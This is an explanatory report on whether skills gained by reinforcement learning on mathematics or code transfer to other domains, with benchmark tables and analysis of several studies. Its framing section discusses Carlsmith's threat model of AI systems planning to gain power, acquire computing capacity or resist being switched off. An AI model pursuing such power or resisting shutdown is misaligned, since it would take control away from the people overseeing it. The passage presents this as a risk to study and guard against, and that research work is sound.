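# Transfer of reasoning and agentic skill from reinforcement learning in one domain

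## Reinforcement learning in one domain and the hope that planning stays there

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by having it attempt a task, scoring each attempt, and making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Since 2024, AI developers have applied it on a large scale to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most of this training has been in mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers. A model that has practised only mathematics may afterwards do better or worse at chemistry questions or office work. Researchers call this change transfer. The training domain is the kind of task the model practised, and the target domain is a different kind on which researchers then test it. Transfer is positive if performance in the target domain rises, and a fall is called forgetting.

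Transfer is commercially valuable because training that improves a model in several fields costs less than training it separately in each. It also matters for safety, because it affects whether a model trained to act in only one domain will plan only in that domain. People could more easily oversee a system that plans only for writing software than one that plans for any task it encounters. Predicting whether planning will stay in one domain requires first understanding how the training works and what it means for a software system to plan.

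### What comes before the domain training

Developers train a language model in a particular domain only after pretraining it, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. During pretraining, the model learns facts, grammar and a good deal of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its starting model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code.

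Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows, teaching the model the form of an answer by having it imitate written demonstrations. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes after SFT. An automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer or running a test suite, scores the model's own attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places preference tuning, which adjusts style and tone to what people like, between SFT and RLVR. Developers often skip preference tuning where a program can judge correctness (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*).

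RLVR can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time, so imitation usually comes first. Verma describes a search agent whose queries were all malformed at the start, so every attempt failed the format check and received the same score. The agent improved only after a few hundred well-formed demonstrations had taught it to pass the check some of the time. A strong enough starting model can skip imitation. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental precursor to DeepSeek-R1, with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining.

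Even this sequence is simpler than current practice. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now also go through "midtraining", a stage between pretraining and SFT. Its recipe, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses up to 500 billion tokens. About two-thirds of that is natural software-engineering material, such as whole code repositories and the changes people have proposed to them. A tenth is recorded sessions of a model working with tools, which cover web search and general tool use as well as programming.

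Researchers measure gains and losses against the base model, which is the model as it stood before the training under study. The base model may already have been through several stages of training. If a study then trains it further on code alone, the resulting model has still been trained on more than code, and any planning it does in a target domain may have been there from the start. Comparing it with the base model separates what the new training added from what was already present.

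The method is recent. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, and Lambert considers it the clearest public documentation of how to train a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same exam during training. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calls RLVR a standard stage in training coding agents.

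Developers have also begun to train specialists in earnest, as an intermediate step toward a generalist model. In a recipe that Lambert describes as popular but far from universal, they first train one model with general SFT. They then turn copies of it into experts, each through further SFT and extensive reinforcement learning in one domain, and train a single model to reproduce the experts' abilities. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each drew on more than ten experts, and Kimi K3 drew on nine.

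### One update, step by step

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced the algorithm to save memory. The "policy" is the model being trained.

1. The training program draws a batch of problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero a batch held 32.
2. The model writes a group of complete attempts at each problem, 16 in that case, which makes 512 attempts. The program records the probability the model gave to every token it chose.
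3. An automatic check scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one; in programming it runs the code against test cases.
4. The program turns the scores into "advantages" by comparing each attempt with the others at the same problem.
5. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens from attempts with a negative one less so. A limit, typically about 20% either way from the recorded probability, keeps one batch from pushing the model too far.

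The adjusted model then writes the attempts for the next batch, and the cycle starts again. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps.

The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about +1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more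 strongly than a common one.

If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare and the group contributes nothing to the update. Mehta and colleagues calculate that, under a pass-or-fail reward, this happens in 43% of groups of eight when the model solves the problem one time in ten, and in 66% when it solves the problem one time in twenty. Problems that the model almost never solves therefore produce almost no learning.

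This arithmetic contains nothing specific to mathematics or code. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it is part of a theorem or of a sentence that begins a second check of the result. If checking tends to occur in correct attempts, the update makes checking more likely. Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, with more reflection and more exploration of alternative approaches, although the reward covered only correctness and format. Such a habit could stay confined to mathematics or appear whenever the model faces a hard question. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred to other domains better than SFT on the same problems.

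### Pass@1 and Pass@N

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in *N* attempts. Take a single problem that the model solves with probability *p*, and let the attempts be independent. The chance that all *N* fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.05 and *N* = 16, the model has about a 56% chance of solving the problem at least once, even though any single attempt fails 95% of the time.

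The formula applies to each problem separately, and putting an average success rate into it gives the wrong answer. One model that Singhal and colleagues tested solved 60.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, in one attempt. If every task had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved about 94% of them within three attempts. It actually solved 72.2%, because its failures cluster on tasks that it hardly ever solves.

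A rise in Pass@1 can therefore mean that a model has gained an ability, or only that it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts. The distinction also matters for planning. A base model that plans in an unfamiliar setting one time in twenty could, after training, do so nearly every time without gaining a new ability, and that would still be a large change for anyone affected by its behaviour.

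### Agents, environments and harnesses

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools and receiving the results, whereas a model answering an exam question writes a single response. The environment is the simulated or real setting where the agent acts and is scored, and the harness is the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and control loop.

Mehta and colleagues often trained the model in an isolated copy of a software repository, with a request for a change. The harness let the model type commands into a terminal and read the output. When a session ended, a set of tests, some of which the model had never seen, determined the reward. The update works much as it does for a mathematics problem. A whole session counts as one attempt and has one advantage, which applies only to the tokens the model wrote, not to tool output.

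Claims about transfer are complicated by the harness, because the same model's scores vary substantially from one harness to another. Mehta and colleagues therefore used the same harness for a given test before and after training. An agent that does badly in a new domain may lack the ability the tasks require, or it may be unused to the tools. Training can also familiarise a model with a harness that the target domain shares, which makes the model's skill look broader than it is.

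### Three versions of the hope

The idea that specialisation could make advanced AI safer predates these models. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examined the worry that AI systems might gain and keep power over people in ways their designers never intended. Two of its definitions clarify what it would mean for planning to stay within one domain.

A system does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans towards an objective and carry them out. Carlsmith's example is a person arranging and taking a trip, who predicts which actions lead to which outcomes and chooses among the actions by how good their outcomes would be. The system need not run any particular algorithm, as long as people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it works this way. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, qualifies. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model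 that merely writes a business plan on request, since the model is not choosing its output to further an objective. A system can meet the definition in some circumstances and not in others.

A planning system has strategic awareness if the model of the world it uses to plan represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo fails this test because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

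The argument about power depends on these properties together. Money, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a system with faulty objectives will usually have a reason to acquire them. Planning with strategic awareness lets it recognise that reason and act on it. Carlsmith calls this hypothesis instrumental convergence and treats it as an empirical claim that may have exceptions. To prevent unintended power-seeking, designers have to ensure that the system's objectives do not lead to it on some set of inputs, and restrict the system to those inputs. The larger the set, the less they need to control which inputs the system receives.

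Specialisation is one of the measures Carlsmith considers. An AI system that is skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems much less dangerous than a generalist and about as useful for curing cancer. Designers can also tune a specialist harder for its one function. On the other side, generalists may cope better when tasks change, and several specialists can be harder to coordinate than a single assistant. Carlsmith then adds a possibility of another kind, a system with broad abilities whose strategically aware planning operates only on a narrow set of inputs. (The same work also gives reasons to expect planning and strategic awareness to emerge whether or not designers aim for them.)

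Put beside the definitions, this passage yields three separate hopes, and evidence against one can leave the others standing.

Narrow competence, where the system is good at its own domain and poor at everything else, is the most demanding version of this hope. Such a system might plan in pursuit of bad objectives, but it would lack most of the means to achieve them. Carlsmith argues that people can more easily anticipate and correct a less capable system, and that a system which would struggle to get and hold power has a stronger incentive to cooperate. The amount of protection depends on the domain, since a system that specialized in breaking into computers and copying itself would still be dangerous. If training in one domain improves skill in others, that is direct evidence against narrow competence.

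Confined planning is the hypothesis that a broadly competent system plans only on inputs from its training domain. It might answer questions about law or politics very well without choosing its answers for their effects. Carlsmith contrasts planning with reflexes such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove, and outside its domain the system's behaviour would be closer to a reflex, however polished the result. In the argument from instrumental convergence, the usefulness of power affects a system's behaviour through its planning. If the system plans only within its domain, the argument applies only there, and designers can concentrate on getting the objectives right for that domain's inputs. Evidence against confined planning would be a model that, far from its training tasks, pursues an objective over many steps and changes course when its actions do not have the effect it needs. High scores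 outside the domain would not be enough, because the hypothesis already assumes broad competence.

The weakest hope allows that the agent may plan in other domains too, and supposes only that its plans lack strategic awareness. The agent might then plan in the full sense to organise a conference or run a warehouse, even in pursuit of a faulty objective, without considering how more computing power or freedom from shutdown would help it achieve that objective. It could still cause harm, like the faulty grid controller in Carlsmith's example that sends electricity to only one of two towns, but it would not be trying to gain power or resist correction. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires a system both to have the relevant knowledge and to use it in planning. A language model that could write an accurate essay on the advantages of not being switched off, but never used that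 knowledge in planning, would still count as lacking strategic awareness.

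## What training on mathematics alone does to other abilities

Narrow competence is the easiest of the three hopes to test, because researchers can train a model on mathematics alone and then measure it on other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that already did well in mathematics, as well as models they had trained themselves on a single set of mathematics problems.

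### An audit of published models

Huan and colleagues used three groups of tests. The mathematics group contains the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and OlympiadBench. Their "other reasoning" group contains GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists) and ACPBench (multiple-choice questions about planning problems). The "non-reasoning" group contains CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), IFEval (following exact instructions), HaluEval (spotting invented facts) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

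To compare models that had improved by different amounts, they defined a Transferability Index. For each test, the relative gain is the change in score divided by the base model's score. The index averages the relative gains in a target group and divides the result by the average relative gain in mathematics:

Index = 100 × (mean relative gain in the target group) / (mean relative gain in mathematics)

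An index of 50 means that the target group improved half as much, in relative terms, as mathematics did. A negative index means forgetting.

In the published comparison, all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had a negative transfer index on non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. The two methods differed less on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, where only one of the 15 models had a negative index. The paper's headline finding, that most models strong in mathematics fail to transfer their gains, therefore rests mainly on the non-reasoning tests.

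The SFT models also had more ability to lose, because seven of the nine started from versions that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, while all six reinforcement-learning models started from versions without that tuning. Before any mathematics training, Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model scored 80.0 on IFEval and 64.6 on HaluEval, compared with 47.4 and 17.2 for the untuned version.

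Relative gains also distort the index when a base score is close to zero. The highest non-reasoning index in the audit, 104.5, belongs to a small model that rose from 0.3 to 1.3 on CoQA and from 1.1 to 2.1 on HaluEval, and got slightly worse on the other two tests. A very large gain in mathematics, by contrast, makes forgetting look mild. DAPO-Qwen-32B, the only reinforcement-learning model with a negative index, fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 52.1 to 25.5 on HaluEval, but its index is only −6.8 because its average relative gain in mathematics was close to 400%.

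Averaging can also hide a loss within a group. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 49.2 to 39.1. Its index for other reasoning was still 59.9 because its scores on LiveCodeBench and ACPBench at least doubled.

### The same problems, learned in two ways

In their controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues removed the difference in starting points by training every model from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, using about 47,000 mathematics problems. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO for 140 steps, with 16 attempts at each problem and a reward for a correct final answer. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions to the same problems and trained the smaller model to imitate those with correct answers. They made two SFT versions, one from solutions written in Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode,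 which reasons at length before answering, and one from solutions written with that mode off.

| Group | Test | Base model | RL | SFT (thinking) | SFT (no thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| | MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
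| | LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| | ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| | HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| | MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| | IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| | HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised all twelve scores. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on thinking solutions nearly matched it on three of the four mathematics tests, but made programming worse and lowered all four non-reasoning scores, with the HaluEval score falling almost to zero.

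The index for the reinforcement-learning model depends heavily on two of these rows. Its relative gains in mathematics are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of about 176%. Its gains on the non-reasoning tests are 182% for CoQA, 9% for MC-TACO, 1% for IFEval and 14% for HaluEval, an average of about 52%. Dividing the second average by the first and multiplying by 100 gives the 29.3 that Huan and colleagues report. Without CoQA, the index calculated from the same scores is about 5.

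The relative gains in other reasoning are 35% on GPQA-Diamond, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 7% on HeadQA and 511% on ACPBench. The paper reports an index of 79.6, but the index calculated from its scores is about 84. Without ACPBench, it drops to about 15.

ACPBench also shows little difference between the two methods, with both SFT versions scoring slightly higher than the reinforcement-learning model. The paper gives the thinking version an index of 68.6 on other reasoning, but the scores yield about 86, marginally above reinforcement learning. The 68.6 may be a copying error, since it is also that model's ACPBench score. Without ACPBench, SFT's index is about zero, compared with 15 for reinforcement learning. These scores therefore do show an advantage for reinforcement learning outside mathematics, mostly from programming and the non-reasoning tests. A poor result in mathematics can also raise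 the index. SFT without thinking has the highest value in the experiment, 741.5, because the formula divides by its very small improvement in mathematics.

The table gives the reinforcement-learning model a mean of 60.0 on other reasoning, but the model's four scores average 51.0. The thinking SFT model averages 45.3, so the gap is about 6 points, not the 15 implied by the printed mean.

The abstract of the version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead attributes transfer to on-policy training, which uses text that the model itself has written. This applies to both reinforcement learning and supervised learning. If so, imitating another model's solutions would be the cause of the forgetting.

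### Ability or answer format

The base model's score of 10.7% on ACPBench is suspiciously low, since random guessing would beat it on any multiple-choice test with nine or fewer options. A pretrained model has learned to continue text, so it may pick the right option but fail to state it in the format the scoring program requires, or keep writing after it has answered. If so, any training that teaches the model to finish with a clear answer would raise the score, which would explain why reinforcement learning and both kinds of SFT all raised it to between 65% and 70%.

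A later experiment supports this reading. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same Qwen3-14B-Base with its own chat template, the standard markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, and it scored 54.3 on ACPBench. After they trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, it scored 66.1. That is close to the 65.4 of Huan and colleagues, but the gain is 12 points instead of 55. MATH500 shows the same pattern. Scores rose from 60.4 to 87.8 in Huan and colleagues' experiment and from 75.5 to 87.4 in the later one.

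Older Qwen models are just as sensitive to prompt format, though not always in the same direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template substantially lowered the scores of two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, and concluded that studies using the template probably underestimate starting accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also warns that prompt format can greatly change the baseline of Qwen's mathematics models.

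If format explains most of the ACPBench gain, mathematics training taught the model less about planning than the scores suggest. In that case, pretraining had made the model broadly competent, so it could already answer many planning questions before the mathematics training. A format effect would therefore not support the view that the model's competence is narrow.

Format can also make forgetting look worse than it is. Huan and colleagues tested Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B with and without thinking. It scored 5.5 with thinking and 70.7 without on HaluEval, 2.6 and 44.1 on CoQA, and 42.9 and 90.5 on IFEval. Both modes use the same weights, so forgetting cannot explain the gaps. The thinking-mode scores are close to those of the model trained by SFT on thinking solutions.

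One prompt, for example, asks for a resignation email and requires the model to repeat the request word for word first. The reinforcement-learning model repeated the request and wrote the email. The SFT model began by discussing what the user wanted, which already broke the rule, and then kept going over the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens without producing the email. This is a real failure for a person who needed the email, but it happened because the model didn't stop deliberating, so it is little evidence about whether the model can write one. Long deliberation is not the whole explanation, since the model trained with SFT on solutions without thinking also scored 3.3 on HaluEval.

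Cheng and colleagues scored HeadQA and MC-TACO by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, so it did not have to write one. After SFT, their Qwen model went from 36.1 to 36.4 on HeadQA and from 50.0 to 66.7 on MC-TACO. It scored zero on HaluEval and a science test, both of which required a written answer. This difference suggests that much of the model's knowledge survived and that it had stopped giving answers in a usable form.

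Answer format does not explain all of the changes. In one HaluEval item that Cheng and colleagues examined, the model had to judge the claim that *First for Women* began publication before *Arthur's Magazine*, given a passage that dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s. The base model correctly judged the claim false. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model accepted it, though both answers were in the required format.

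Training on mathematics produced an equally clear gain on one instance of BoxNet, a puzzle in which the model must write a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets. In this instance, the blue box has to pass through an adjacent square first. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT never solved it in 1,024 attempts, but succeeded 749 times after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Cheng and colleagues compared a plan from before training with one from after. Both were correctly formatted, but the earlier plan delivered only the red box. This is better evidence about planning than a multiple-choice score, because the model has to produce the plan. The task still falls short of agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense, because the model writes the whole plan at once and never has to respond to the results of its actions.

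### Qwen and Gemma move in different directions

The BoxNet result comes from a larger comparison. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on Huan and colleagues' problem set, using GRPO for 200 steps. They also trained both models with SFT on the same 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The table shows 13 of their 18 tests. ToolUse requires a correctly formed call to a software tool, CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and WildGuardTest measures whether a model refuses requests when it should.

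| Test | Qwen base | Qwen RL | Qwen SFT | Gemma base | Gemma RL | Gemma SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
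| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Science | 42.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 tests lie outside mathematics. On eight of them, reinforcement learning moved the two models in opposite directions. For example, Qwen improved at planning questions and got worse at calling tools, while Gemma did the reverse. Both models improved on LiveCodeBench and CoQA but declined on IFEval, HaluEval and the two tests of how a model handles harmful requests, although Gemma's losses there were under two points. Overall, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests and Gemma on four.

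Cheng and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the combination of training data, test and base model, and they explain it by which solution strategies training makes more or less common. Instruction tuning may also contribute, since Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been through it and Qwen3-14B-Base had not. Gemma started with a much better CoQA score and a higher MATH500 score, and it gained only two points on MATH500 from the training, compared with Qwen's twelve. Comparing the two models therefore cannot separate the effect of model family from the effect of the stage of training at which the experiment began.

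The Qwen half of the study used the same base model, collection of problems and algorithm as the experiment by Huan and colleagues, so the results should have been similar. Reinforcement learning again did much less damage than SFT on tests that require a written answer, and it again improved programming. But IFEval and HaluEval, which had risen slightly in the first experiment, fell by about seven points each in the second. AIME 2024 reached only 33.1 after reinforcement learning, compared with 55.7 in the first experiment, and this time SFT did far better than reinforcement learning on that exam and on GPQA-Diamond. The runs differed in length and in how the researchers prompted the models, and either difference could have affected the results. Small gains or losses outside mathematics evidently do not replicate reliably, even between two experiments on the same base model.

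The damage from SFT depended strongly on the student model. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on ten and better on four. Cheng and colleagues suggest that solutions written by a Qwen teacher are closer to what a Qwen student would have written. This fits the on-policy explanation that the damage comes from imitating unfamiliar text.

They also tested how well early progress predicts later progress by fitting curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continuing the Qwen runs to step 350. The curves predicted later progress well in mathematics but less reliably in programming and planning, so a developer who watches only the training domain would have a poor idea of how other abilities are changing.

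### Small tests, leaked tests and random rewards

Each AIME exam has 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three percentage points. Averaging over many attempts reduces the effect of luck on a model's score, but it cannot make 30 questions representative of mathematics. Cheng and colleagues counted how many questions Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the count fell from 27 to 25 on the 2024 exam and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 exam. These changes come from four questions, and for three of them the change depends on only one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. A statistical test gives *p* = 0.5 for each exam, so chance could easily produce a difference this large.

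Too few attempts per question can also create an apparent loss. Gemma's 2.2-point decline on GPQA-Diamond, one of the eight tests on which its score and Qwen's moved in opposite directions, was measured with three attempts per question. When Cheng and colleagues drew 1,024 attempts per question under slightly different settings, the average success rate fell only from 39.0% to 38.6%. The drop on CodeContests was still about two points with the larger sample.

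Contamination is a different problem, because a model whose pretraining data included a test's questions may recall the answers instead of working them out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the automatic checks used for RLVR, describes a simple way to detect this. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked for the rest. It reconstructed the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. Comparing a model with its own base version does not fully solve this, because further training could make memorised answers easier to retrieve. The denominator of the Transferability Index includes MATH500, so contamination there can distort the index even if every other test is clean.

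Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers*, its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Qwen's gain was much smaller on AIME 2025, and random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the comparison and again found large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and negligible gains for Llama. It also found that Qwen improved even when training rewarded wrong answers.

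Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. If a coin toss decides the reward, updates for and against any habit should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues point to the limit that GRPO places on each update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%. For a token at 90%, the ceiling would be 108%, so the limit never blocks a rise. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen's mathematics models tend to reason in a code-like style that works well for them. Others attribute the gains to contamination, noting that only correct rewards produced stable improvement on an uncontaminated test. A third group argues that the effect of the limit is too small to matter and that strong enough models outside the Qwen family also benefit.

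*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on one model family. A version of OLMo-2 trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem accompanied the string. If the prompt alone can bring out useful behaviour, some random updates can reinforce that behaviour and make it more reliable, even though the reward contains no information about correctness.

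The same thing could happen outside mathematics. A model that becomes more dependable at giving a definite answer might do better in medicine or planning even if it learned nothing from the mathematics. To measure how much of the gain depends on getting the mathematics right, researchers could train one copy of a model with correct rewards and another with random ones, on the same problems and for the same number of steps, and then test both outside mathematics.

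## Which reasoning domains gain from one another

To learn whether mathematics is special as a training subject, researchers have to train copies of one model on different subjects, not only on mathematics, and test every copy on all of them. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this for six kinds of reasoning in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*.

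### A map of six domains

The team collected about 92,000 problems with automatically checkable answers, in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tabular reasoning. The logic problems include zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out which attributes belong to which person, and ARC-AGI, where the solver infers the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In simulation, the model predicts a program's output, or finds an input that would produce a given output, without running the program. Tabular problems are questions about one or more tables.

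More than half of the collection is mathematics, so the transfer experiment used 3,000 problems from each domain. The team trained seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base, one on each of the six domains and one on all 18,000 problems, then repeated the experiment with the 32-billion-parameter version.

*What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), a summary from MBZUAI, the university where much of the research team works, reports that training on any one of mathematics, code and science improved the other two. Logic, simulation and tabular tasks improved mainly with training on the same kind of task. For example, training on logic puzzles did not help with tables, and training on simulation did not help with logic. The larger model showed nearly the same pattern, although its tabular scores also rose modestly after training in other domains. A model trained on a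 mix of the domains did about as well in each as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 7B model on their whole collection and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, which other groups had trained from the same base model, mainly on mathematics. Their model scored 82.6 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, while Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 67.4 and SimpleRL 58.1. On zebra puzzles it scored 39.4, while the other two scored 1.0 and 0.6. At 32B, however, Open-Reasoner-Zero beat their model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by 55.7 to 50.6, even though only their model had trained on science problems.

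The zebra scores may reflect answer format more than logic. The scoring gives partial credit, and randomly filling in a grid of ten people would get about a tenth of the entries right, so a score of 1% or less suggests that the mathematics models rarely produced a grid the scoring program could read.

### Is pretraining the reason?

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from pretraining. Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained much mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning in almost any domain can bring out abilities the model already has in those subjects. The data contained far less material resembling zebra puzzles, so the model has to learn that skill by training on such puzzles. If this is right, skill in the subjects that pretraining covers best should depend least on the domain used for reinforcement learning.

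Their Pass@N results fit this account. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model caught up with the model trained on all six domains once each had 64 attempts per problem. On zebra puzzles the trained models stayed ahead, which suggests they had learned to solve puzzles the base model could not. The team cautions that Pass@N also depends on sampling settings. At 32B, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME as well.

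They did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained, though, and two other explanations are hard to rule out. One is that the tests differ in difficulty. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains readily raised scores on easy tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval, but raised scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench much less. The logic and simulation tests include some of the hardest in the study, and the team chose to keep only large zebra puzzles. Scores on a logic test as easy as MATH500 might also have improved with training on other domains.

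"In domain" also means something narrower for logic and tabular reasoning than for mathematics. The team generated its own zebra puzzles for both training and testing, and the tabular training and test problems come from the same two datasets. A model trained on either domain is therefore tested on almost exactly the task it was trained on, whereas the mathematics tests are separate exams that cover many topics. This advantage for logic and tabular training could make transfer from other domains look weak by comparison.

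The map is also based on few tests. Science and simulation have only one each, with 200 questions. At a score of 30%, a test of that size has a standard error of about three percentage points. The team tested each model every ten steps and kept the version with the best average across all 13 tests. This favours versions that do well outside their training domain and hides any forgetting that happens later in training.

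Forgetting did occur when the training problems were hard. In a separate experiment, the team trained the 7B model for 200 steps on either mathematics problems of mixed difficulty or harder ones. The harder problems raised the AIME score from 15.8 to 21.7, but HumanEval accuracy was 9.2 points lower than after mixed training and collapsed partway through the run. Scores on the harder tests outside mathematics changed little or improved. Two models trained on mathematics could therefore differ substantially in how well they program.

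*When Domains Interact* (2026) independently supports the central finding. Training on puzzles raised accuracy on a puzzle test to around 30%, while training on mathematics, science or logic improved it little or not at all. The paper gives the same explanation, also as a hypothesis.

### Eighteen published models

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 published models with their base versions on 16 tests of mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and fact-checking against tables. The models have 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Seven started from distilled models, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

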